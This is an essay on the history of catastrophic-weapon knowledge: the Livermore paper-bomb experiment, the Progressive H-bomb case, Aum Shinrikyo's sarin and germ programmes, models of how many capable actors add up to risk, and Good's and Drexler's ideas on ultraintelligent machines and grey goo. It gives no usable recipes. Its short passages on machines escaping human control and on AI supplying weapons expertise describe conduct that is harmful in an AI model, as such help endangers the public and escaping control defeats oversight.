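Nobody built the bomb, but the laboratory tested it hypothetically in April 1967, after Eby and Germain had examined the design using computer programs that the designers had not been allowed to use. Eby and Germain disagreed with some of the designers' figures and thought their confidence in the expected yield unwarranted, but the overall verdict was favourable. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, edited the summary report. Dobson remembered Frank telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that gets government records declassified. Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, to present their results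 in the style of a television news programme.

The Department of Energy has withheld the report's conclusions, its bibliography and most of the design. When Joseph Durso requested the designers' full report through MuckRock, a site for public-records requests, officials replied that they had found it but that reviewing it for declassification would take "quite a long time". In *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), the National Security Archive called for more openness about only a small part of this material, and found it hard to fault the government's caution over design information. Because of that caution, outsiders cannot tell whether the physicists relied on hundreds of ordinary publications or on a few that revealed too much.

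The three physicists had a great advantage over the wartime scientists. In an interview quoted by Nautilus, Dobson said, "we knew it could work." Szilard's circle had tried in 1939 to hide the evidence that a chain reaction was possible, but after the bombing of Hiroshima everyone knew that it was. The three could also draw on twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Much of the reactor literature came from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which promoted civilian nuclear power abroad.

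### What the experiment did not test

Press accounts exaggerated the story. The summary line of Stober (2003), *No Experience Necessary*, credits "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge", which is roughly right about their knowledge of weapons but wrong about their knowledge of physics. The *Guardian* headed its account "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb", although the post-docs were not students and had not built anything. Boing Boing (2008) repeated the claim that they had built a bomb, describing a "homebrew A-bomb" made by "two plucky youngsters".

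At one of the briefings, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank suggested not, because Livermore hired selectively, especially for postdoctoral positions, and he put the three designers in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had the laboratory's computers and a committee of experts who answered their questions in writing. The written answers were a poor substitute for working with colleagues, as the designers complained, but a group working alone would have had neither the computers nor the committee.

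The sixth operating rule, which matters even more, told the physicists to assume that any material could be made into any shape, to "remove fabrication and procurement problems" from the experiment. Selden said years later that the final document was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device. But the shop would have needed plutonium and people who could work with it safely. Frank also doubted the popular belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, which is the problem of tacit knowledge.

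In the preface, Frank names two major technical problems for a country that wants a small stockpile: manufacturing the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in the explosion) and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt with design. In a short appendix on costs, C. R. Henry estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Henry called the production of plutonium the weapon's major expense. Many governments could have raised $60 million in 1967, but that is 6,000 times the budget of Nielsen's imaginary teenager, without adjusting for inflation.

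The experiment suggests that a country able to produce the fissile material could probably design a weapon without much delay, even if it had to rely on a few good physicists and a library. That was worrying for a government trying to limit the number of nuclear powers. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what a private group could do.

### Ted Taylor's warning

A private group might not have to produce the material if it could steal some. This possibility troubled Theodore Taylor, one of the most gifted American bomb designers. In 1965 he decided to work on the international control of nuclear energy, and he moved his family to Vienna to see how the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors kept track of nuclear material. He later helped found a company that studied whether groups other than governments might use nuclear explosives. The nuclear industry was then planning to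 extract plutonium from spent fuel and ship it between plants as an ordinary commercial product, and Taylor wanted much stronger protection for it.

The writer John McPhee brought Taylor's argument to a wide public in *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). In one scene the two men visit the World Trade Center in New York, and Taylor mentions a way to make a bomb that is "so simple that I just don't want to describe it", because doing so would go over his "threshold". He does say that a crude bomb of unpredictable yield would have a better than even chance of knocking a tower down. He had good reason to withhold the method, since people could see the need for better locks and guards without knowing it, and the details would have been useful mainly to a thief.

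Taylor also set a lower standard than Livermore had. Dobson and Selden wanted a design that a government could trust without a test, and they spent an extra year on it. A terrorist might accept a bomb that could fizzle, and so might need less design work than the Livermore experiment suggests. But the experiment did not cover the problems of theft, handling and construction that a terrorist would also face.

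Taylor's refusal may not have kept the method secret, because he had already told readers that an easy one existed. Nielsen compares this to folk stories in which speaking a demon's true name summons it. At least two readers of McPhee's book tried to design a weapon themselves. Nielsen, citing the 1979 book *Nuclear Nightmare*, says that one of them, Peter Zimmerman, worked out a design after reading Taylor's remarks. Zimmerman was a trained physicist, so his design adds little to what Livermore had already found.

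The other reader, John Aristotle Phillips, was a Princeton undergraduate who became famous. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, he had transferred from Berkeley and needed a good mark in a seminar on arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. In 1976, with Dyson as his adviser, he set out to show that a student could design a plausible bomb from public sources. He described himself as a below-average physics student and reasoned that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could."

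Phillips got an A, but his paper is much weaker evidence about who can design a weapon than the Livermore experiment. A grade on a student paper is not the kind of check that Eby and Germain carried out at Livermore, and a Princeton physics student advised by Freeman Dyson, even a weak one, is not "almost any intelligent person". Time later reported that the paper showed how easily a rogue group could build a suitcase-sized bomb, that the government classified it and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. The more usual version of the kidnapping story is that a Pakistani official tried to buy a copy of the paper. Phillips did make Taylor's point vivid for people who would never have read a study of plutonium shipments.

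### The *Progressive* case

*Time* also mentioned that Phillips's sources were all public but became a top-secret document once he had assembled them. A federal court considered the same idea in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February the magazine's managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

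The government's case rested on the Atomic Energy Act, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified them. In *'Born Classified'*, the press lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out that, unusually, the government did not have to show that an official had ever stamped the information secret or that anybody had leaked it. The government argued that even facts from public sources could become secret when a writer combined them, if the combination would do immediate and irreparable harm. Morland and the editors answered that any diligent person or foreign government could find the same material. They wanted to show that the secrecy was a sham and that it kept citizens from debating nuclear policy.

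A collection of information can plausibly be more dangerous than its parts. A library holds many true statements about physics along with many false or irrelevant ones, and picking out the right few and putting them in order takes real work. Judge Robert Warren made this point in his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), citing the French physicists of the late 1930s, who for about a year overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction that seems obvious in hindsight. But the argument has no clear stopping point, since a good textbook is also a collection of this kind.

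Warren did not have to rely on it alone, because he also found that some of Morland's concepts were not public. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, supported this finding in a sworn statement for the government. In reply, an expert for the magazine cited one of Bethe's published articles.

Warren granted the injunction on 26 March. To his knowledge, it was the first time an American court had restrained a publication in this way. He wrote that the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry as well as resourceful scientists, and "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." Dobson and his colleagues had reached a similar view as designers, since they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. Warren feared that the article would help a medium-sized nation avoid some failed approaches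 to building the weapon, which only five countries had.

Warren decided the case on what he called the disparity of risk. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning gives great weight to the worst outcome anyone can name. It also requires some estimate of how much one article would change the odds, and Warren found that the article could shorten the time certain countries would need to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists urged the two sides to settle out of court and predicted that genetic engineering might one day produce a similar dispute.

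The injunction lasted less than six months. It gave other people a reason to look for the secret, and by going to court the government had in effect confirmed that Morland had got important things right. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory and a programmer named Charles Hansen joined the dispute with letters of their own. Hansen sent his letter, which described the main parts of a hydrogen bomb, to Senator Charles Percy and copied it to several newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The next day, with the design now public, the Justice Department moved to drop its cases against *The Progressive* and a student newspaper at Berkeley, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November, and no higher court ruled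 on whether the government may suppress a collection of public facts.

Szilard's 1939 plan failed because one laboratory refused to join, and forty years later one small newspaper was enough to defeat the government's statute and court order. The consequences were much milder than Warren feared. Since 1979 only India and North Korea have newly claimed to have hydrogen bombs, and experts dispute India's claim. Neither country's progress was clearly due to a magazine article.

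### Why the recipe was incomplete

By 1979 professional physicists, and perhaps an undergraduate, had designed plausible atomic bombs without access to secrets, though none of them had any fissile material. In the early 2000s Joe Biden, then a senator, described a device that government weapons scientists, rather than outsiders, had built and shown to senators. He said they had made it from parts anyone could legally buy, and that it was complete except for the fissile material, which nobody can buy.

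Two large gaps remain between experts being able to design a weapon and anyone being able to make one. The first is in skill, and it may be narrowing as more of the relevant knowledge becomes public. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, thought a terrorist group could succeed, but only "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources." The second is in access to fissile material, and a published design doesn't narrow it, because anyone using the design would still have to build a reactor or an enrichment plant, or steal the material from a guarded facility.

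Fissile material is well suited to government control because it is rare, hard to produce and difficult to hide from inspectors in the quantities that matter. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial plutonium extraction in the United States, so the trade that had alarmed Taylor did not develop there. But guards and treaties can fail, and the cost of production could fall. Nielsen has calculated that the electricity needed to match the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. A large American hydrogen bomb, including development, cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. Most of the expense of a first bomb is in building the industry to produce it, and a much easier way of making the fissile material would remove most of that expense.

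Even then, one home-made bomb would destroy part of a city but would not end civilization. Nielsen accepts that easily made nuclear weapons would not be an existential risk by themselves. But he thinks that a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, while a world with thousands of rogue owners could not, and that one of their attacks might set off a war between the great powers.

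## Aum Shinrikyo and the question of who would use such a recipe

Unlike the outsiders who designed atomic bombs on paper between 1964 and 1979, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause a catastrophe, and it had money and scientists. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Writers on existential risk and their critics both often cite the group, but they draw opposite lessons from it.

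Much of what is known about the group's weapons comes from its own members. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese second edition of a 2011 study, relied on interviews with and letters from former members, several of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began the interviews in 2008. The prison allowed an hour at most and no recording. The head of the biological programme never spoke to the team. Danzig and colleagues blurred or withheld some technical details so that the study would not help anyone repeat the group's work.

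### From a yoga studio to mass murder

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who had failed to get into university, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. The next year a magazine printed a photograph in which he seemed to be floating, and many people came to him hoping to do the same. In 1987 he renamed himself Shoko Asahara and the group Aum Shinrikyo. It had 1,300 members then and about 4,000 by the end of 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. *Chemical/biological terrorism* gives a worldwide total of about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and assets of more than $1 billion. Members who moved into its communes handed over everything they owned, and newcomers paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood.

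Some of the recruits had useful training. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in research at a steel company. Seiichi Endo had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto, Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Most of the men around Asahara had loved science fiction since childhood, and they talked about plasma guns and giant mirrors in space as seriously as they did about real weapons.

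Asahara had predicted an apocalypse since 1985. At first he taught that his followers could prevent it if 30,000 people renounced the world, but only 390 had done so by the end of 1989. Bleek traces how this teaching became a belief that the apocalypse was certain and only members would survive it, and then a belief that the group should bring it on. The violence also grew in steps. In 1988 a member accidentally drowned during a religious exercise, and the leaders secretly burned the body because they were applying for legal recognition as a religion. A few months later they strangled one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave the group. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara told the killers they had done the family a favour, because the victims' souls would be reborn in a higher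 world.

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. He decided the public was not worth saving, and soon ordered his scientists to obtain botulinum toxin, one of the most powerful poisons known.

### Failed germs and a nerve agent that worked

Endo's team collected soil, tried to grow the bacteria that make the toxin, and produced a yellow liquid, which Danzig and colleagues estimate at up to 450 tonnes. In the spring of 1990, members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Asahara had called his followers to an island far from Tokyo to escape the disaster.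 About a thousand came, and many renounced the world while they were there, so the failed attack still helped the group recruit.

In 1993 the group tried anthrax. Neighbours of its building in Tokyo complained about the smell, but again there is no evidence that anyone was harmed. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground. They contained a strain that vets use as a vaccine. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make people like him waste their time.

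The chemical programme went better. By the summer of 1993 Tsuchiya had made a small amount of sarin, using methods he had learned largely from published literature. Murai then asked him for about 70 tonnes. The group built a factory, and about a hundred members worked on it. A United Nations estimate put the value of the factory and its contents at $30 million. The first edition of the Danzig study said that the factory had produced a little sarin. After further interviews, Danzig and colleagues concluded that all of the group's sarin had come from laboratories and none from the factory.

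Aum's first attempts to use sarin, against the leader of a rival religious movement, failed. In one attempt, the truck caught fire and the sarin nearly killed one of the attackers. On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin in Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were about to rule in a case involving the group. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight people and injured about 200. The police found weedkiller in a victim's house and focused their investigation on him.

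On 1 January 1995 the press reported that investigators had found traces of sarin chemicals near one of the group's compounds. The group's leaders ordered the sarin stock destroyed. In March they learned that a police raid was coming, and Tsuchiya hurriedly made a fresh, impure batch. On the morning of 20 March five members punctured bags of it on trains heading for the government district. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. The usual figure of 6,252 injured includes mainly people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues think a few hundred had severe physical injuries, though some victims had problems with memory and coordination for years. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

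### The sarin that could have killed four million people

Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as writing that police found "enough sarin in Aum's possession to kill over four million people". The claim does not fit the chronology. Police raided the group's buildings on 22 March, two days after the attack, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The factory had made no sarin, and Nakagawa had got rid of the laboratory stock, about 20 litres, in the first two months of 1995. Tsuchiya's last batch was six or seven litres, and the attackers took bags of it onto the trains, where police later recovered three unopened ones.

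*Chemical/biological terrorism* reports that the group had acquired more than 100 tons of ingredients for sarin. The figure of four million is probably an estimate of how many lethal doses these chemicals could have made, although its origin is unclear. The group would have needed a working factory and competent engineers to turn them into sarin, and it had neither. Counting doses also assumes that each one reaches a different person. The group's two deadliest attacks, one of them on packed commuter trains, killed about twenty people in total.

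Nielsen also calls the chemical and biological efforts "especially successful", which is wrong about the biological work. But Danzig and colleagues think people underrate the chemical programme because the last batch was made in a hurry, and that the subway attack would have killed many more people if the group had kept its purer sarin. Nakagawa believed that mass production was only a few years away.

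### Proof of motive or proof of difficulty

Nielsen brings up Aum to answer the objection that nobody wants the end of the world. Educated people with money did work towards an apocalypse for about five years, and Nielsen fears that superintelligent AI would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence". The case is good evidence of motive, but it needs some qualification. The group expected its own members to survive, so it was not trying to kill everyone. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, and most of the 10,000 Japanese members knew nothing about the weapons. Danzig and colleagues found no strategy behind the choice of weapons, and they mention a comparison with children in a playground who get bored with one toy and run to the next. Besides its connection to the prophecy, the underground attack seems to have been meant to confuse the police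 before the raid.

Sceptics point to what the group failed to do despite years of work and a great deal of money. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, many experts saw the 1995 attack as a "qualitative leap" that would inspire imitators, but others did not. Several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited these forecasts about a quarter of a century later, when no non-state group had carried out an attack on the predicted scale.

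Both sides can find support in the work of Danzig and colleagues. The summary of the first edition, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, describes failures like Aum's as "less a source of comfort than a warning", because a group that keeps trying may succeed. It also notes that even expecting a police raid badly disrupted the programmes. This happened in late 1990, when the arrest of three leaders over a land purchase frightened the group into dismantling its weapons work, and again in early 1995. The police were not looking for weapons the first time, and Japan had no law against making poison gas.

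The difference between Aum's chemical and biological programmes matters more here than the number of failures. Sarin kills the people it reaches and does not multiply, so a working factory could have caused a massacre but not the end of civilization. A living agent that spread from person to person might do far more harm. Aum's biological work concentrated on botulinum toxin and anthrax, which do not spread that way. Members reportedly travelled to Zaire to look for Ebola, but there is no sign that they brought any back. Aum never possessed a weapon that could have ended civilization, and it made no progress with contagious agents, the type most likely to do so.

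### Knowledge that is not in the instructions

Danzig attributed the difference mainly to practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the launch of the study, as quoted in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). With chemical weapons, he said, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." In the study, he and his colleagues compared work with microbes to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language, which people can learn only partly from books. Endo had trained in viruses but was working with bacteria. Reading was enough for Tsuchiya, a trained chemist, at the laboratory bench, but not for Murai and his engineers in the factory, who tried to scale up a laboratory procedure without knowing how to run a plant.

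The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. American designers told them in interviews that equations and computer programs only approximate an explosion, and that a designer needs years of work alongside experienced people to learn when to distrust the calculations. Even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb at Los Alamos, needed more than five years to build its own after deciding to do so. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everybody stopped designing nuclear weapons, and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would be to some extent uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover a good deal.

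The Livermore experiment seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, since Dobson and Selden didn't need an experienced weapons designer to help them. But their reviewers thought they were overconfident about the yield, and judging a yield is the sort of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi believed came with experience.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using the history of state programmes and interviews with people who had worked in them. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet one plant needed years and experienced staff from other sites to reproduce a weapon already in production elsewhere, even though it had the written procedures. She argued that organization matters as much as individual skill. People in a laboratory solve problems by talking to each other, and secrecy stops them from talking. Aum also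 had organizational problems. Its leaders gave weapons work to trusted insiders instead of looking for the best-qualified people, and a scientist's religious rank counted for more than his results. When Tsuchiya complained about a bad method, he got a scolding because its supporters ranked above him.

It is hard to draw a general rule from one failed programme. Bleek thinks Aum's clumsiness contributed to the failure as much as the inherent difficulty of the work did, and a calmer group might not repeat its mistakes. So many things went wrong at once that nobody can say how much each contributed.

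The usual reply to the argument from tacit knowledge is that technology keeps turning skill into things people can buy. Sequencing DNA once required a trained biologist to do demanding work by hand. Later a machine did it, and now a student can mail a sample to a company and receive the sequence in a file. Kits replace recipes that used to take months to master, commercial laboratories do the work for a fee, and software handles decisions that once required experience. A skill that was tacit in 1990 may therefore be no obstacle today. Nielsen goes further, expecting a superintelligent AI to supply most of the missing expertise, including some of the ability to run experiments.

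The reply is right about the direction of change, but a kit removes the need for skill from only one of a project's many steps. People also need experience most when a step goes wrong and the manual doesn't explain why, as happened to Endo for most of three years. And when people buy a skill as a service instead of learning it, the company can turn them away, and their order can be checked. This safeguard disappears if the equipment becomes cheap enough to own.

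### Who might want it

Torres, the historian of human extinction, tried to classify the possible users in *Agential Risks* (2016). Torres complained that the field had studied dangerous tools in detail but neglected the agents who might use them. As a test, Torres asked who would press a button that would destroy the world. The five answers were superintelligent machines and four kinds of people.

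- Religious terrorists who think the world must end before a better one can begin. Aum is the standard example.
- Ecoterrorists who regard humanity as a disease of the planet. In the 1990s a group calling itself the Gaia Liberation Front argued for human extinction and discussed engineered viruses as a means.
- Idiosyncratic actors with private grievances. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill all of mankind.
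- Rogue states, whose leaders might prefer general destruction to defeat.

Torres has elsewhere added people who reach the same conclusion through moral philosophy. If reducing suffering is all that matters, painlessly ending all life would count as a success. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed this out in 1958 as an objection to the theory.

The list shows that the wish can arise from several unrelated sources, so defeating one ideology would not remove it. The list gives little indication of how many people would act on the wish. Harris recorded a fantasy in his journal, and the Gaia Liberation Front is not known to have attempted anything. Nobody has counted the people who would go through with it, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual".

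Very few attempts are recorded. Bleek, writing in 2011, knew of only two efforts outside governments to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air: Aum's, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. There were also smaller plots, such as that of two college students arrested by Chicago police in 1972, who had been growing bacteria and talked of wiping out humanity and starting again with a chosen few. But a count of attempts leaves out people who would have tried if it had been easy.

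Airline pilots offer a rough comparison, since each of them could kill a planeload of people. Investigators have blamed about half a dozen airliner crashes since 1980 on a pilot who acted deliberately. The best known is the Germanwings crash of 2015, which killed 150. With a few hundred thousand pilots at work, fewer than one in a million does this each year. Airlines screen their pilots, which should make the figure lower than for people in general. But someone who crashes a plane usually wants to die and does not care who else is killed, and a wish to kill everyone on Earth must be much rarer.

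### What happens when many people are able

Very rare intent may still be enough if many people have the means. Suppose that N people are able to use a recipe for ruin and that each of them does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a particular person refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. So:

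yearly risk ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If a million people can use the recipe and p is one in a billion, Np is 0.001, so the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and civilization would last about a thousand years on average. If ten million people can use it and p is one in ten million, Np is 1 and the risk in the first year is 63 per cent. Most of the difference comes from p, which is a hundred times higher in the second case, while N is ten times higher. With ten million people and p still at one in a billion, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent.

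Nobody knows p to within a factor of a hundred, and it could be learned only slowly from experience. Suppose that for thirty years a million people had been able to destroy civilization and none had done so. If p were one in ten million, the chance of that outcome would be only 5 per cent, so it would be evidence against a p that high. But if p were one in a hundred million, the chance would be 74 per cent, and if it were one in a billion, 97 per cent. The thirty years would hardly help anyone choose between those last two values, though the danger is ten times greater under one than the other.

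The formula also assumes that every attempt succeeds and that people do not influence each other. Failed attempts, like Aum's, would lower the risk. Imitation could raise it, though perhaps not by much, because a successful attempt would leave few people alive to copy it.

### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

The physician John Sotos used the same arithmetic to estimate the lifespan of civilizations in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), a paper first circulated in 2017. This lifespan is the term L in the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy might be sending out signals.

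Sotos's model has two inputs. E is the number of people (or other entities) able to end civilization with biotechnology, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. The civilization's lifespan, L, is then less than 1 divided by E × P. To estimate E roughly, Sotos counted people who had published relevant papers listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. P has to be a guess. If E is 100,000 and P is one in ten million, for example, E × P is 0.01, and a civilization has an even chance of lasting 69 years. Sotos found median survival times of decades to centuries for humanity, even with values of P that he considered optimistic.

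He then applied the result to other planets. If half of the remaining civilizations die in each median lifetime, about one in 10^24 is left after eighty lifetimes. This would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen signs of other civilizations even though the galaxy is old and large. The explanation works only if nearly all civilizations develop biotechnology before they settle other star systems, and none of them finds a defence.

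Having published a paper is poor evidence that someone could end civilization. Many authors contributed only statistics or patient records, and even a skilled molecular biologist may not know how to make a weapon. So E could be far too high for today, though Sotos was mainly concerned with a future when the techniques would be easier.

The assumption that motive and ability are independent is weaker still. The model can give everyone the same P, even though people's chances vary, because only the average affects the total. But it has to be the average among people who are able. Someone who has spent ten years training in biology has usually shown patience and an ability to work with others, and has a career to lose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among those who think ability and destructive motive have rarely gone together. If so, a P that fits the whole population is too high for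 PubMed's authors, and the lifespans Sotos calculates are too short.

There are exceptions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself before any trial. Aum shows that motive and ability also need not belong to the same person. Tsuchiya joined after what he took to be an out-of-body experience in front of Asahara's photograph. He said that when he first made sarin, he believed the group needed it to prepare for a chemical attack by its enemies. He had a reason to say so, but if he was telling the truth, Asahara had the motive and relied on Tsuchiya's skill, and a count of people with both would have missed them.

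Any protection that the link between ability and restraint provides now depends on the skill being hard to acquire. If kits and software let ten million untrained people do what a million specialists can do, the newcomers will not have had the years of training that made the specialists a safer group, so p will rise along with N.

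## Self-replicating machines and the case for building AI first, 1965 to 2014

If dangerous skills keep getting easier to acquire, one possible response is to build a machine clever enough to protect people from one another. The British statistician I. J. Good came close to this idea in 1965, when he opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary maker James Barrat says he thinks the wartime machines had shown Good what computers could do, and that Good wanted help with problems like the nuclear arms race, pollution and war.

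Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. The condition is also circular, because anyone who cannot yet control the machine has little reason to trust its advice on how to control it.

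The argument does not establish how large the explosion would be. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, the total improvement could never exceed twice the first. Good expected much more. He thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, but he had no way to test this.

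Other people had already worried about clever machines. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote to a newspaper that machines were evolving much faster than people and would one day rule them. He proposed destroying them all. Turing said in a 1951 talk, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled. In another talk that year, he said he expected machines to take control eventually, and cited Butler. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM, Good said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it.

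### Assemblers and grey goo

Good had not named a particular weapon for his machine to guard against. The American engineer Eric Drexler described one in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought the word "nanotechnology" to the public. Drexler proposed building objects by placing molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. A molecular-scale machine called an assembler would do this under the control of a program. A replicator would be a machine that could copy itself, and an assembler with the right program and raw materials could be one. Living cells already copy themselves using molecular machinery, so Drexler's proposal did not violate the laws of physics.

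The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, count him among the first scientists to worry about them. Drexler made the worry famous by warning that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days. People who followed nanotechnology called this the grey goo problem, although the replicators need not be grey or gooey.

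Drexler's example, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, is a replicator of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second. It therefore copies itself in a thousand seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. Since every copy also makes copies, the number doubles each time:

number after t seconds = 2^(t/1000)

In ten hours the replicators double 36 times, to about 69 billion. If their atoms are carbon, each replicator weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and the total mass grows as follows.

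| Time | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | About a milligram |
| 18 hours | 66 | About a tonne |
| 29 hours | 105 | As much as all the carbon in living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | As much as the Earth |

Drexler knew that the replicators would use up their bottle of chemicals long before the last row. Until then their numbers would grow exponentially, as in Szilard's chain reaction, which is why replicators would make such a good recipe for ruin. Kahn's Doomsday Machine would have cost billions because somebody had to pay for all of it, but the owner of one free-living replicator would get further copies for free, up to the number the environment could feed.

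Designing the first assembler would be very difficult, and Drexler expected AI to help. He argued that assemblers would in turn speed up AI by building tiny computers on which a machine could think more than a million times faster than a person, getting through a year of human thought in about half a minute. Drexler wanted cooperating democracies to reach the technology first, because a hostile state that did so could use replicators to conquer or kill everyone else. He also wanted the democracies to build "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would patrol the environment as white blood cells patrol the body.

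### How fast the goo could spread

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed attempt to calculate limits on grey goo in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). Ecophagy means eating the environment. Freitas thought grey goo was very unlikely to arise by accident, because a device that could digest every kind of living matter would be so complicated to design. But he also calculated what would happen if somebody built one.

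Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the world, but someone who released them from aircraft at ten thousand evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours. Scarce elements might slow them more than distance would. Designs of the time used much more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, unless a better design used less.

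Freitas's strongest limit was heat. He assumed that the replicators would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of living matter they converted. He put the total mass of living matter at 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so converting all of it would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. Over 20 months, that is nearly 10^16 watts, a little over 5 per cent of the solar power in his model, and enough to warm the Earth's surface by about 4°C. Faster replicators would warm it more and so be easier to notice.

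This shows that grey goo would be conspicuous, but not that it is impossible. By Freitas's own figures, if nothing stopped replicators until the Earth's surface reached the boiling point of water, they could complete their last doubling in about 12 days, and nobody would be alive by then. He also calculated that very fast replicators would warm the world to an average of 27°C by the time they made up a thousandth of one per cent of living matter. Heat would slow them after that, leaving about seven months to act, but people would have to fight them in a climate already some 12°C hotter than today's. The defences he had in mind were nanomachines about as advanced as the replicators.

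Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians mailing list, wrote in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that he had "a number of concerns" about Freitas's paper, but he thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had too often consisted of generalities. That spring, Bill Joy's warning had given grey goo a much larger audience.

### Why nobody needs free-living replicators

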